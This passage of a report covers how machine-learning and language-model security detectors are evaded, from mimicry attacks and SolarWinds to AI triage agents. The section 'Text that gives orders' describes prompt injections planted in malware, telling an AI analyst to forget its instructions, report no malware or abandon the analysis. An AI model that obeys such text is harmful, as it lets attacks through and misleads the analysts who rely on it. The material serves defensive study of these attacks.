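One difficulty is that normal traffic varies enormously, even over short periods, as the payroll example shows on a small scale. Another is that organisations rarely share recordings of their traffic, because these contain private information, and labelled examples of real attacks are even scarcer. Errors also do more harm than in most uses of machine learning. A shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but each false alarm takes an analyst's time, and most alarms will be false because attacks are rare.

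An anomaly need not be an attack, and this objection is the hardest to answer with more data. The detector flags unusual activity, but the analyst needs to know what the activity means, a problem Sommer and Paxson called a semantic gap. The meaning can depend on local policy, since a university may permit file sharing that a tax office forbids. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to apply machine learning to a narrow, clearly defined task and to study closely what the detector had learned.

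Google later built a system that addresses part of the argument. The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019) summarises a talk by Alex Kantchelian, a Google engineer whose team wanted to detect improper access to the company's internal documents. Kantchelian agreed that anomaly detection had a reputation for producing irrelevant alerts, and that a company suffers too few successful attacks to train a classifier on them.

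The team therefore invented its malicious examples. Each training item paired an employee with a document. The program represented the employee by details such as job title and department, and the document by the people who had opened it. Pairs from the company's records counted as normal. As abnormal examples, the program used random pairs that had never occurred, such as a receptionist and the hardware designs for an unreleased product. This turned anomaly detection into ordinary classification, with plenty of examples in both classes.

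In two years of use, the system detected the early stages of a simulated attack and caught employees looking for documents to help a competing business. Its false positives included people changing jobs. Kantchelian described the false positive rate as very low but gave no figure in the published summary.

The method reduces the shortage of labelled attacks, and it narrows the semantic gap because an analyst can check why a receptionist opened a design file. But it concerns access to documents, where job titles explain much of what is normal, and a connection record between two machines has less of this context. The method also assumes that attacks resemble random pairs, so a thief who used a stolen account to open only the documents its owner normally reads would look like the owner.

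Later work has done less to address the shortage of real attacks for testing. Even the Illinois supercomputing centre's four years of records contained too few successful attacks to calculate a reliable detection rate. The semantic gap also remains, and it affects hand-written rules as well as machine learning. The centre's hand-written rules raised many alerts about harmless activity.

### Resembling normal activity

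In a mimicry attack, the intruder arranges harmful actions to match what a detector has learned to accept. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) demonstrated this against pH, a learned detector that ran on a single computer. pH monitored system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file. While learning, it stored the sequences of six consecutive calls that each program normally made. Afterwards, it counted sequences it had not stored.

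The attacker only needs every short sequence of system calls to be in the store, even if no genuine run of the program would combine those sequences. Wagner and Soto also found that nearly every system call could be inserted without changing anything important, much as spammers pad messages with ordinary words. They rewrote an existing attack so that it still worked and pH did not detect it.

pH was vulnerable partly because it ignored the details of each call. It recorded that a program had opened a file, but not which file. Later researchers built detectors that also learn which details are normal, and these are harder to mimic.

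Wagner and Soto assumed a well-informed attacker in their demonstration. They chose pH mainly because its full source code was available, and they supposed that an attacker could guess its store of normal sequences by studying similar computers. Such guessing is less plausible for a network. Computers with the same software behave much alike, but two agencies' traffic can differ a great deal, so an intruder may have to observe a network from inside before imitating its traffic.

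Wagner and Soto also described attacks that need no disguise because the detector does not record the harm they do. A hijacked mail program could change a word in every third message from the head of a company without making any unusual system call. Retraining pH would not help it detect this, because its data contain no evidence of the change. An agency that investigates a missed attack has to know whether the attack was disguised or left no evidence in the data, because a better classifier can help with the first problem but the second requires a different sensor.

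### Using the victim's own accounts and tools

An intruder with a stolen password can log in as an employee and use the administrative programs already installed on the agency's computers. Security staff call this "living off the land". It requires little or no malware, so an attachment scanner has little or nothing to examine, and the traffic can be the same as an administrator's.

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state, hid its activity by using valid accounts and tools built into Windows. It also sent its connections through hacked home and small-office routers so that they seemed to come from ordinary internet users. The group entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and in some cases kept its access for at least five years. CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies described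 the group in joint advisories in May 2023 and February 2024.

The 2024 advisory added that the intruders may sometimes have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, so as not to trigger alerts about unusual behaviour. If so, they were imitating normal use, as in a mimicry attack. But the advisory did not report that a learned detector had classified the activity as normal. The case also does not show whether Einstein could detect the group's methods, because Einstein covers federal civilian agencies and the victims were mainly infrastructure operators. Much of the activity took place inside the victims' networks, where a sensor at the network boundary could not observe it.

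In August 2025, US and allied agencies issued an advisory on Chinese state-backed campaigns against telecommunications, government, military and other networks. The intruders focused on routers, including the large ones that carry traffic between networks, and altered them to keep long-term access. Most routers can't run the security software that protects an office computer, and an intruder who controls a router may be able to copy the traffic that passes through it. The advisory therefore describes a gap in monitoring and is not evidence that anyone fooled a classifier.

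To detect a misused account, an agency needs records of who logged in, from where and what they did. GAO found that as of August 2023 only three of 23 agencies had reached the government's highest level for keeping such logs. Another 17 were at the lowest level, which the government labels "not effective". An anomaly detector at one of those 17 agencies would have had little data to learn from.

### Shifting the baseline slowly

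A detector with a fixed baseline produces more false positives as an agency's work changes, so developers often let it keep learning. An intruder can then raise the baseline gradually. Suppose the payroll detector now moves its average a tenth of the way towards each day's total, and raises an alert only when a day's traffic is more than twice the average. If the intruder adds enough traffic each day to bring the total to one and a half times the current average, the average rises by 5% a day. Assuming the computer's ordinary traffic stays constant, the intruder can remove four gigabytes in 32 days without an alert, compared with 400 days in the earlier example. On the last day the computer sends about 340 megabytes, nearly seven times its original daily amount.

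This is a form of poisoning, although nobody has mislabelled any data, because the detector treats traffic that caused no alert as normal. Comparing current traffic with the baseline from two months earlier would reveal the change, but it would also flag every office that had legitimately grown.

No official account of Volt Typhoon or the SolarWinds intrusions describes this technique. An intruder who was already active while the detector was learning may not need it.

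### Can an intruder make the changes that researchers make?

Researchers often test network classifiers on public collections of connection records. Each record is a row of numbers, such as the duration of a connection, the number of packets sent (the small units into which networks divide data) and the average packet size. In many studies, researchers alter these numbers until the classifier's output changes, then report the share of attacks that evaded it. The objection to altering lists of malware features applies here too, because an intruder sends traffic and cannot edit the row directly.

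A malicious connection of 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has an average packet size of 500 bytes. A program searching for a way to evade detection might reduce the average to 300 without changing the other two numbers, but no such connection can exist. The intruder could bring the average down to about 296 by adding eight packets of 40 bytes each. That would raise the packet count to 18 and the total to 5,320 bytes, and either change might make the connection look more suspicious.

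An intruder can't control some values, such as how much data the victim's server returns or how busy other people's computers keep that server. An intruder can usually add data or delay, but can't send less than the attack requires. A study that reports a high evasion rate after changing such values freely shows that the classifier is sensitive to them, but not that a real attack would get through.

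The objection is weaker when malware contacts a server the attacker owns, because the attacker then controls both ends of the connection and can change the size and timing of messages in both directions. An experiment that alters only those values, and keeps them consistent, is much more realistic. The objection also doesn't apply to Wagner and Soto's result, because they built an attack that ran. The most convincing network experiment would likewise send real traffic past a working monitor and confirm that the attack still succeeded before counting the alerts.

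Few intruders may need anything so elaborate, because one with a valid password already has traffic that resembles an employee's.

### Einstein before SolarWinds

GAO's January 2016 audit found that Einstein detected intrusions only by signature. It had 228 sensors and more than 9,000 signatures, of which about 2,300 were active at any time. GAO checked the signatures against 489 known weaknesses in five common programs, including Adobe Acrobat and Microsoft Office, and found some coverage of 29, or about 6%. Coverage was better for 12 well-resourced groups or campaigns of the kind that governments sponsor, with reasonable coverage of eight and partial coverage of four.

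DHS officials replied that they had never intended Einstein to cover every weakness, and that agencies were also responsible for their own defences. They acknowledged that many agencies' own systems probably had more signatures. This weakens the criticism that coverage was low, but leaves unclear what a second, smaller set of signatures added for those agencies. DHS had spent over $1.2 billion on the wider programme by the end of fiscal 2014.

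GAO recommended that DHS study whether Einstein could also detect departures from normal behaviour. By the 2018 audit, DHS had concluded that it could, and officials said they were putting this function into operation. GAO also found that DHS still had no measures of the system's quality or accuracy. So when Einstein's hardest test began about a year later, neither Congress nor the agencies could have known how often it was wrong.

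### What Einstein missed, and what it later found

SolarWinds makes Orion, software that helps organisations manage their networks. According to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into the company as early as January 2019. In February 2020 it began inserting malicious code into a file that SolarWinds distributed in its own updates. Nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tainted update. The intruders later exploited fewer than 100 of them, including nine federal agencies.

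The code stayed dormant for about two weeks after installation to avoid detection. It then collected information about its surroundings and contacted the intruders' servers. The intruders chose which victims to pursue and sought long-term access through legitimate accounts and applications. A private security company found the first evidence in November 2020, months after the intrusions began.

In a letter to Senator Ron Wyden, CISA (2021) explained why Einstein had not raised the alarm. The explanation differs for each stage of the attack:

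| Stage | Could a boundary sensor record it? | Why Einstein did not stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The agency installs the update | The download, yes | The update came from the genuine supplier, and no signature for the code existed |
| The code contacts the intruders' servers | Yes, if the agency routed that traffic past a sensor | Nobody had yet identified the servers as hostile |
| Intruders move between machines in the agency | No | Einstein monitored traffic entering and leaving the network |
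| Intruders read email held in Microsoft's cloud | Often no | They could connect to the cloud without crossing the agency's boundary |

Einstein missed the malicious code and its messages because it had no signatures for them, not because it misjudged them. It is less clear whether the intruders also evaded a detector that used machine learning. CISA told Wyden that it had installed a tool at two internet service providers that applied machine learning to network data. It called the tool "limited in its ability to detect verifiable malicious network-based activity", and added that commercial products that did not rely on signatures had also missed the intrusions.

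A machine-learning tool was therefore in place and did not reveal the campaign. But CISA did not disclose whether the nine agencies' traffic passed through those two sites, or whether the tool had given any of it a high score that nobody followed up. From public information, the failure could have been a lack of data, a neglected alert or a false negative, so SolarWinds is weak evidence about how easily an intruder can fool an anomaly detector.

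Einstein 1's sensors had recorded at least some of the malicious connections, but nobody knew which ones were malicious until investigators learned which servers the malware had contacted. CISA then searched the connection records for those servers and identified agencies that might be victims.

A fixed firewall rule could have done better than any of these detectors. SolarWinds' chief executive had told Wyden's office that Orion servers did not need to connect to unknown servers on the internet. CISA agreed that a firewall blocking all their outgoing connections would have neutralised the malware, and it had seen victims whose firewalls blocked these connections and who suffered no further intrusion. It cautioned that some agencies might be unable to work under such a rule and that the rule would not stop every kind of attack. But when a server has only a few legitimate contacts, an agency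 can list them instead of inferring what is normal from past traffic.

CISA also told Wyden that it was moving its detection from the network boundary to the servers and workstations inside agencies, with the help of $650 million from Congress. That would give it evidence of an intruder's movements inside a network, which a better boundary classifier could not provide.

### Einstein's successor

CISA has since transferred much of Einstein's work to the Cyber Analytic and Data System (CADS), for which it requested $424.9 million in its 2024 budget. Federal News Network reported that CADS was to take over Einstein's core infrastructure, analytics and information sharing. In March 2023, DHS's Office of Inspector General recommended that CISA make a long-term plan for who would own, operate and maintain the analytics.

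The anomaly detector that CISA listed as operational in December 2024 analyzes Einstein sensor data within CADS and combines two tools that CISA had previously listed separately. CISA published no detection rate or false positive rate with the listing, so outsiders can't tell whether the detector would do better against another SolarWinds than the limited 2021 tool would. Analysts review its output, which helps with the semantic gap between flagging unusual activity and knowing what it means.

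The system's funding is uncertain. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the administration's fiscal 2027 budget proposed cutting CADS by 55% and CyberSentry, its counterpart for infrastructure operators, by 75%. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics specialists, reported that the National Cybersecurity Protection System, the budget name for the programme that includes Einstein, would receive nothing. The sensors might keep running anyway, since CADS had already taken over parts of the programme.

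The House Appropriations Committee's report of 5 June 2026 trimmed CISA's budget but directed the agency to sustain or expand nearly all its missions, according to the think tank FDD (2026). CADS still had funding that summer, with about $58.6 million approved as of August for one procurement line, which is only part of the system's budget (OMB 2026). If later cuts shortened the time CISA keeps connection records, the agency could lose the means it used to trace possible victims of the SolarWinds attack.

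## What changes when the security tool is a language model?

An anomaly detector can flag a strange transfer, but an analyst still has to find out what it means. Developers have begun to give part of that work to large language models. Unlike a conventional classifier, a language model can search for more evidence and write a verdict with reasons. This lets it use facts that nobody chose as features in advance, such as a new contract or a clerk's job title. But it can also invent a finding or give different answers about the same file.

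### How a model investigates an alert

To investigate the payroll computer that sent four gigabytes to an unfamiliar address, a program gives the language model the text of the alert, instructions for judging it, and a list of tools, such as a search of the agency's logs. The model outputs a request, perhaps for every connection to that address in the past month. The program runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model outputs its next request. This repeats until the model outputs a verdict, either to dismiss the alert or to escalate it to an analyst. If the agency's records show that it has just hired a new storage supplier, the model can cite that as a reason to dismiss the alert. Developers call a model that works in such a loop an agent.

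The tools for examining a suspicious program include a decompiler, which converts machine code into an approximation of the original source code. An agent could compare the bank details on the contractor's invoice with those on earlier bills.

The Frontier Model Forum says language models can take on several of a security analyst's tasks, including ranking alerts by urgency (triage), sending them to the right team, piecing together evidence after a break-in and explaining a decompiler's output. It expects people to keep making the important decisions.

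In December 2024, CISA listed generative AI, which produces text or code, among the techniques behind three of its four threat tools: the malware analysis tool and the two anomaly detectors. The malware tool best fits the language-model design because it helps analysts interpret code, but it was still at its first stage. CISA did not specify what the generative part of each tool produces, so the listing does not prove that a language model writes verdicts in any of them.

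At an event in May 2026, CISA reported that AI automation had improved triage, but such automation does not necessarily involve a language model. Lauren Wind, the agency's acting deputy chief technology officer, said at the same event that everyone was "a little bit catching up to industry on agentic", according to CyberScoop.

Agencies have a strong reason to want faster triage. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports many incidents in which attackers used AI agents against federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. The agents use familiar techniques but work faster and against more targets. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an attacker who had several agents test malicious code against different security products.

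### Project Ire on easy and hard files

Microsoft's Project Ire, a prototype from 2025, analyses a program without information about where it came from. Conventional tools first identify the file's type and map its structure. A language model then works through the program's functions, calling decompilers and a sandbox as needed, and adds each finding to a "chain of evidence". A separate validator can compare the claims in the draft report with that record, using statements from Microsoft's malware experts.

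Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports two tests. The first used public collections of Windows drivers, the programs that let Windows control hardware. Ire detected 83% of the malicious drivers and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones. The second used nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated tools had failed to classify and that were waiting for a human expert. Ire detected 26% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones. Of the files it flagged, 89% were malicious.

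The second test is closer to the work an agency would want done, because the files were newer than the models' training data and every correct detection saved an expert some work. But the three rates together imply that slightly more than half of the hard files were malicious, and that about half of the files Ire did not flag were malicious too. Its "malicious" verdicts were therefore worth acting on, but a "benign" verdict was almost no evidence that a file was safe.

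The 89% precision also depends on the high proportion of malicious files. If only 1% of the files were malicious, the same detection and false positive rates would give a precision of 6%.

These are Microsoft's figures for its own product, Ire, which it plans to deploy inside its Defender organisation under the name Binary Analyzer. *Project Ire*, the later Microsoft page that describes this plan, repeats the precision and detection rate for the drivers but omits the results for the hard files.

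### Six models, 1,195 programs

*MARS* (Choi, 2026) compared six language models from several developers on the same 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, about half of them malicious. Each model received a summary of each program, including its imported functions and the text inside it, and returned a label. Choi counted both "suspicious" and "malicious" as alerts.

| Model | Windows: detection rate | Windows: false positive rate | Linux: detection rate | Linux: false positive rate |
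|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.7% | 0.3% | 89.6% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.7% | 1.0% | 92.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.0% | 2.4% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Gemma4-31B | 76.7% | 1.7% | 85.9% | 0.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.3% | 10.4% | 59.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.3% | 18.5% | 95.0% | 3.3% |

An agency that bought a product "powered by a language model" would know little about its accuracy until it knew which model the product used. Replacing the model in an update could also change the product's false positive and false negative rates, even if the supplier changed nothing else.

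The best models' excellent scores don't prove that they understood the programs. Choi also trained a simple classifier on five facts about each file: its size, the type of processor it was written for, how random its bytes were, and whether it was packed or signed. Each score is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless files labelled correctly. The simple classifier scored 93.6% on Windows, compared with 92.4% for the average language model, and 88.8% on Linux, compared with 90.9%. It had an advantage because it had trained on files from the same collection. But its scores also show how well basic facts about a file predicted whether it was malicious in this collection, where 88% of the programs for older 32-bit Windows processors were malicious, compared with 14% of those for 64-bit ones.

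Choi then ran three of the models ten times on each of 59 programs. For 70% to 90% of the Windows programs, depending on the model, all ten runs gave the same result on whether to raise an alert. For Linux programs the range was 86% to 100%. A conventional classifier with fixed settings gives the same file the same score every time. If a language model blocked a contractor's file, the contractor might get it through by sending it again, which didn't work for Blue Glacier. An attacker might get a malicious file through the same way.

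To make verdicts easier to inspect, a developer can have the model list specific claims about a file, each with a category and a severity, and use a fixed formula to add them up. Choi found this 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points less accurate than asking for a verdict directly. But it leaves a better record, from which Choi recomputed all 9,456 stored verdicts exactly, including those from two models that their provider had since withdrawn. Such a record would help an agency that had to explain a blocked bid 109 days later, although replaying the formula can't show whether the model's claims were true.

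### When a search finds nothing

Tests of alert triage have produced very different results. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 caught 48 of 50 attacks and wrongly flagged none of 50 harmless alerts. On a second set, it caught four of five attacks and wrongly flagged none of 30 harmless alerts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet also caught four of the five but wrongly flagged three of the 30. Five attacks are too few to give a reliable detection rate. The testers supplied a recording of the relevant traffic with each alert, so the models didn't have to find it.

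In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-stage attack. They gave each agent one alert at a time and access to the surrounding logs, which it had to search itself. All the agents used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The first five designs in the table are common, and the researchers built the sixth, AIDA, after studying where the others went wrong. Some of the counts are calculated from the rates they published.

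| Design | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|
| A few searches, then a verdict | 91 | 1 |
| Each search guided by the last result | 116 | 15 |
| Majority vote of three investigations | 122 | 3 |
| The model reviews its own verdict | 115 | 65 |
| The model writes and answers checking questions | 158 | 69 |
| AIDA | 7 | 12 |

The common designs failed most often when their searches returned no records. The second design in the table dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts in those cases, compared with 30.3% when at least one search had found something. The agents treated an empty result as evidence that the alert was harmless, even though the search may have covered the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Because most alerts are harmless, this usually led to the right answer, which would make the mistake hard to notice in daily use.

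Having the model check its own work introduced more errors than it corrected. The design that reviewed its own verdict corrected 16 errors and introduced 79, mostly without retrieving anything new. The design that used checking questions corrected 25 and introduced 132.

AIDA divides the work among three components. The first gathers evidence and proposes a verdict. The second receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. The third makes the final decision or orders another round of searches. It requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than the earlier designs did. AIDA missed 3.1% of attacks, compared with 40.4% for the best of the common designs. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others.

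Dividing the work among components may matter less than the instructions and the model. On a sample of 300 alerts, AIDA's first component alone had an F1 score of 0.917 and used less than a fifth as much text as the full system, which scored 0.952. The difference in scores could be due to chance. When the researchers ran the full system on other models, F1 scores ranged from 0.098 for one small model to 0.952 for another of similar size.

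AIDA also did well on a second recorded scenario, catching 19 of 20 attack alerts with two false positives. But in the main test, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. Of the other five, AIDA missed all three from another kind of scan and one of the two raised when the intruder gained administrator privileges, the stage an agency would most want to catch. Five alerts are too few to estimate a detection rate, so AIDA's performance on the later stages of an attack remains largely unknown.

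The Illinois supercomputing centre had almost 13,800 alerts a day left after automatic blocking. At AIDA's false positive rate of 1.2%, at most about 160 of these would be falsely escalated each day, which a team of nine could manage. At the reported 11 cents an alert, AIDA would cost about $1,500 a day. However, the test counted scans as attacks, and failed attempts, mostly scans, made up at least 27% of the centre's alerts. Unless the centre told the agent to ignore them, analysts would still receive far more alerts than they could read.

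### Text that gives orders

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is analysing as one stream of text. The developer can mark where the untrusted part begins and tell the model not to obey any instructions in it, but the model may still obey them. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for attempts to exploit this weakness. In the invoice email, the injection could be a hidden sentence claiming that the accounts office has already approved the message. A spam filter that scores words would at most count the sentence in the email's favour, whereas a language model might take it as an instruction to deliver the email.

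The first publicly documented malware that tried to evade detection by giving instructions to an AI model appeared in June 2025. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an unfinished program, named Skynet by its author, that contained a message telling any AI model to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. The attempt failed when Check Point tested it on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which both continued the analysis.

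SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt, in a spying program for Macs that the company links, with high confidence, to North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks and repeated failures, written to look as though they came from the software that runs the AI analyst. They are apparently meant to make the model abandon the analysis, not declare the file safe. SentinelLABS did not report testing whether they work. No conventional scanner on VirusTotal detected the file at the time, but the messages weren't aimed at those scanners, so this isn't evidence that they worked.

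SentinelLABS also mentions two cases of malicious code in the software supply chain, the packages and tools that developers use to build other programs. Code known as Hades began with a fake header meant to confuse AI-assisted analysis. The leaked code of Shai-Hulud contained a string meant to stop Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from examining it. SentinelLABS does not report whether either attempt worked.

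The known attempts therefore show that attackers are interested, but the only one with a reported test failed. Choi's experiment gives some idea of what might happen with other models. Choi planted instruction-like text in the summaries of malicious files, although the prompt already told the models to ignore instructions found there. Across three models, the planted text had no clear overall effect on the detection rate. But when Gemini 2.5 Flash had to list claims for the formula to score, 28 of the 44 malicious files it had previously flagged no longer raised an alert. The equivalent figures were 5 of 75 for Gemma4-31B and 0 of 64 for GLM-5.2. Some of the 28 might have changed anyway, because Gemini's answers varied so much between runs. Choi also altered the summaries rather than the programs, and did not adapt the text to each model as a determined attacker would.

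Because fake error messages can stop a model's analysis, it matters what an agency's system does when the model returns no verdict. In Choi's test, 11 malicious programs produced so much text that none of the six models gave a usable answer. If the system holds such files for a person to review, an attacker who stops the analysis gains only a delay. If it lets them through, the attacker gets past the model without having to fool it.

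Prompt injection can do more damage when the model is allowed to do more. Check Point noted that some analysts already let models run commands on a computer while examining malware. If a model only writes reports, an attacker who manipulates it can mislead the reader, but if it can release quarantined mail, it could deliver the attack itself. SentinelLABS advises developers to treat the contents of a malware sample as hostile and be ready to keep them away from the model entirely. This advice is hard to follow fully because a model needs to receive code to explain it.

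Language models are also still vulnerable to older methods of evasion. When Choi added harmless-looking material to the summaries, the share of malware caught by the direct verdicts fell by 4.4 percentage points. Removing obvious indicators, such as web addresses, lowered it by 10 points. These losses are modest compared with those of MalConv or the Cylance product, though the tests are too different for a fair comparison. Reading a program function by function, as Ire does, should make padding less useful to attackers, but Microsoft has not published a test of this.

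### Can busy analysts catch the errors?

Written reasons give an analyst something to check, which a score of 0.92 does not. They can also make a wrong verdict more convincing. In one AIDA investigation, the first component proposed that an attacker was using an employee's mail account, with a stated confidence of 95%. It cited seven successful logins from one address within three minutes, too close together for a person. The second component pointed out that an ordinary mail program reconnecting would look the same and that no logins had failed. The third component dismissed the alert. An analyst with only a few minutes and the first explanation could easily have agreed with it.

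A verdict can also be right for a wrong reason. Project Ire correctly identified a program that shuts down antivirus software, but misread one function as a defence against debugging, the step-by-step examination of a running program. The validator marked the claim as unsupported, but a reviewer who cared only about the verdict would have had no reason to notice. Choi cites earlier research in which models' explanations left out factors that had influenced their answers, so even an accurate explanation of the program may not describe how the model reached its verdict.

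Axelsson worried that security staff would stop believing a system that raised too many false alarms. A more accurate tool replaces that risk with automation bias, the psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. About 95% of the alerts that AIDA escalated were real attacks, so an analyst who agreed with every escalation would seldom be wrong and would get little practice at spotting the exceptions.

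Nobody has yet measured how strong this effect is with these tools. Tsegai and colleagues left it to later work to study how analysts use the reports and how often they overrule them, and Choi did not measure the effect either. The Frontier Model Forum cites a randomised trial by Microsoft researchers in which security staff with access to general-purpose AI resolved incidents faster. The AI may have helped them, but staff would also work faster if they accepted every verdict without reviewing it.

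Even attentive analysts can seldom catch the attacks a tool misses, because they usually never see the alerts it dismisses. AIDA's analysts would have received 230 alerts and could have corrected the 12 false positives among them. The seven missed attacks were among the 1,017 alerts that AIDA had closed. If a supervisor rechecked 50 of those at random, the sample would have only about a 30% chance of including any of the seven. The same check on the simplest design, whose 1,112 closed alerts included 91 attack alerts, would almost certainly turn up at least one. Spot checks can therefore expose a bad tool quickly, but they will seldom find the individual attacks that a good tool misses.

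An agency could measure whether analysts rely too much on the model by having them judge a sample of alerts before they see its verdict, then comparing those decisions with their decisions on similar alerts where they saw the verdict first. It could also add a few alerts with deliberately wrong verdicts on an ordinary busy day and count how many of those verdicts the analysts overturn.

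## Which defences make evasion harder, and what do they cost?

Analysts rarely see the files and alerts that a tool dismisses, so the tool itself has to provide most of the protection against evasion. Developers can make a classifier harder to evade in several ways, but each one increases false positives, missed malware or computing time, and none stops every attack.

### Training on disguised attacks

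Ordinary training adjusts a classifier until it makes few errors on its examples. Adversarial training adjusts it until it makes few errors on the worst permitted version of each example:

minimise over θ: the average of [ max L(*f*_θ(*x*′), *y*), for *x*′ in Δ(*x*) ]

*x* is an example, *y* is its correct label, and *f*_θ is the classifier with settings θ. L is the loss, a number that is high when the classifier is wrong. Δ(*x*) is the set of changes the developer expects an attacker to make. The inner step searches that set for the change that produces the highest loss, and the outer step adjusts the settings to reduce that loss.

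A filter trained on spam padded with ordinary words would give those words less weight, so padding would help the spammer less. But the same words would also do less to offset a suspicious phrase in a legitimate message, so this defence can raise the false positive rate.

The method needs a good supply of disguised malware. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that learns to disguise malicious Android apps. At each step, the program either adds a fragment of code from a legitimate app or submits the malware to the detector. When used to attack seven research detectors, it got 78.8% of malicious apps past them within twenty submissions each, although the detectors revealed only their verdicts.

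The researchers then used the program to harden the detectors. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a fresh copy of the program to evade the current version of a detector, then retrained the detector on the disguised apps. Afterwards, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector succeeded 9.9% of the time with the program and 16.3% with an older method, APG. When the researchers hardened the detectors with APG's examples instead, the attacker succeeded 62.4% of the time with the program and 35.6% with APG. APG always picks the change that lowers the detector's score most, so its examples cover fewer kinds of disguise.

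Hardening with REPLICANT reduced the average F1 score on the first month of new apps from 0.80 to 0.75. The score of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell by only 0.015, and it became the hardest detector to evade, while one linear classifier's score fell by 0.18. A supplier's choice of model can therefore matter as much as its decision to use adversarial training.

The protection covers only changes like those in the training data. McFadden and colleagues also hardened the detectors using half of the code fragments. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one who could use all the fragments succeeded 91.3%. They calculated these rates from each fragment's effect on an app's features rather than by running every altered app, so some of the disguised malware might not have worked.

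### A defence that looked strong

PAD-SMA, a defence for Android malware detectors, combines adversarial training with a second model that flags apps that seem to have been altered. In its developers' tests, none of 15 attacks succeeded more than 16.55% of the time. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) tested PAD-SMA against a new attack, sigma-binary, which succeeded 94.56% of the time.

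Android detectors typically record each feature as present or absent, but the earlier attacks calculated fractional changes, such as 0.3 of a permission, and then rounded them, which often undid the attack. Sigma-binary makes the largest changes first, checks the verdict after each one and stops when the detector is fooled. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also ran every attack for up to 10,000 steps and tuned it to each defence. Under these conditions, even two existing attacks succeeded about 80% of the time against PAD-SMA. Much of its apparent strength had therefore come from weak testing.

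The table shows what the defences cost when nobody was attacking, and how often sigma-binary succeeded with different numbers of changed features.

| Detector | False positive rate without an attack | Evasion with up to 10 changes | Evasion with up to 50 changes | Evasion with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 3.13% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training on one attack | 6.45% | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% |
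| Adversarial training on a mixture of attacks | 9.61% | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% |
| PAD-SMA | 10.43% | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% |

The defences made evasion harder. A typical successful attack changed four features on the plain network, compared with 13 on PAD-SMA and 30 on the network trained on a mixture. But an attacker who can add code freely has little reason to stop at ten changes. The two strongest defences also roughly tripled the false positive rate. Out of 10,000 legitimate apps, PAD-SMA would flag 1,043, compared with 313 for the plain network.

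Sigma-binary's success also depended on the attacker knowing about the second model. When the attacker ignored that model, PAD-SMA let through only 3.32% of the altered malware. If a supplier reports a low evasion rate, an agency should therefore ask whether the testers designed their attack for that defence.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi gave the attacker full knowledge of each detector, altered lists of features instead of working apps, and used apps from 2011 to 2018, so the 94.56% is not an estimate of what criminals could achieve.

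### Monotone classifiers

A test can rule out only the attacks that somebody has tried. For attacks that only add material, developers can prove that a detector is safe if it is monotone, meaning that an added feature can never lower its malicious score. The simplest kind adds up weights, as the spam filter does, but allows no negative ones. Let *S* be the features of a malicious program, *o* the features an attacker adds, *b* a constant and *w*ₛ the weight of feature *s*:

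*f*(*S*) = *b* + Σ *w*ₛ over *s* in *S*, with every *w*ₛ ≥ 0

*f*(*S* ∪ *o*) = *f*(*S*) + Σ *w*ₛ over the features in *o* that are not in *S* ≥ *f*(*S*)

If the original program scored above the threshold, the padded program does too, no matter how much the attacker adds or how well the attacker knows the detector.

The drawback of a monotone filter is that nothing can count in an item's favour. In the invoice example, a familiar sender brought the message's score below the threshold. A monotone filter could not lower the score for that reason, so it would stop the fraudulent bill from the hijacked mailbox. It would also stop every regular contractor's honest bill that had the same wording and a new link.

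Herzog and colleagues reduced this drawback with MalSets, a detector that uses multiple-instance learning. This approach treats an item as a collection of parts and flags the whole item if at least one part is malicious. MalSets converts the text of each feature into numbers, and a small neural network then rates the feature on 200 scales. For each scale, MalSets keeps only the highest rating that any feature received, so adding a feature cannot lower that maximum. The final score is a weighted sum of the 200 maxima with no negative weights, so the whole detector is monotone even though the neural network inside it is not.

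MalSets, a malware detector, restricts its final weights. Five kinds of attack all failed to evade it, though each inserted up to 100 code fragments into malicious apps and one assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Without the restriction, the same design missed 96.5% of malware under the strongest attack.

On unaltered apps spanning 30 months, MalSets had an F1 score of 0.38, compared with 0.48 for the unrestricted version. The best of the earlier monotone designs in the comparison scored 0.24. Part of the improvement came from using every feature in an app instead of a fixed list of 10,000. If a legitimate app has all the features of a malicious one, a monotone detector must give it at least as high a malware score. This problem affected 32% of the malware with the fixed list and 3% with all features.

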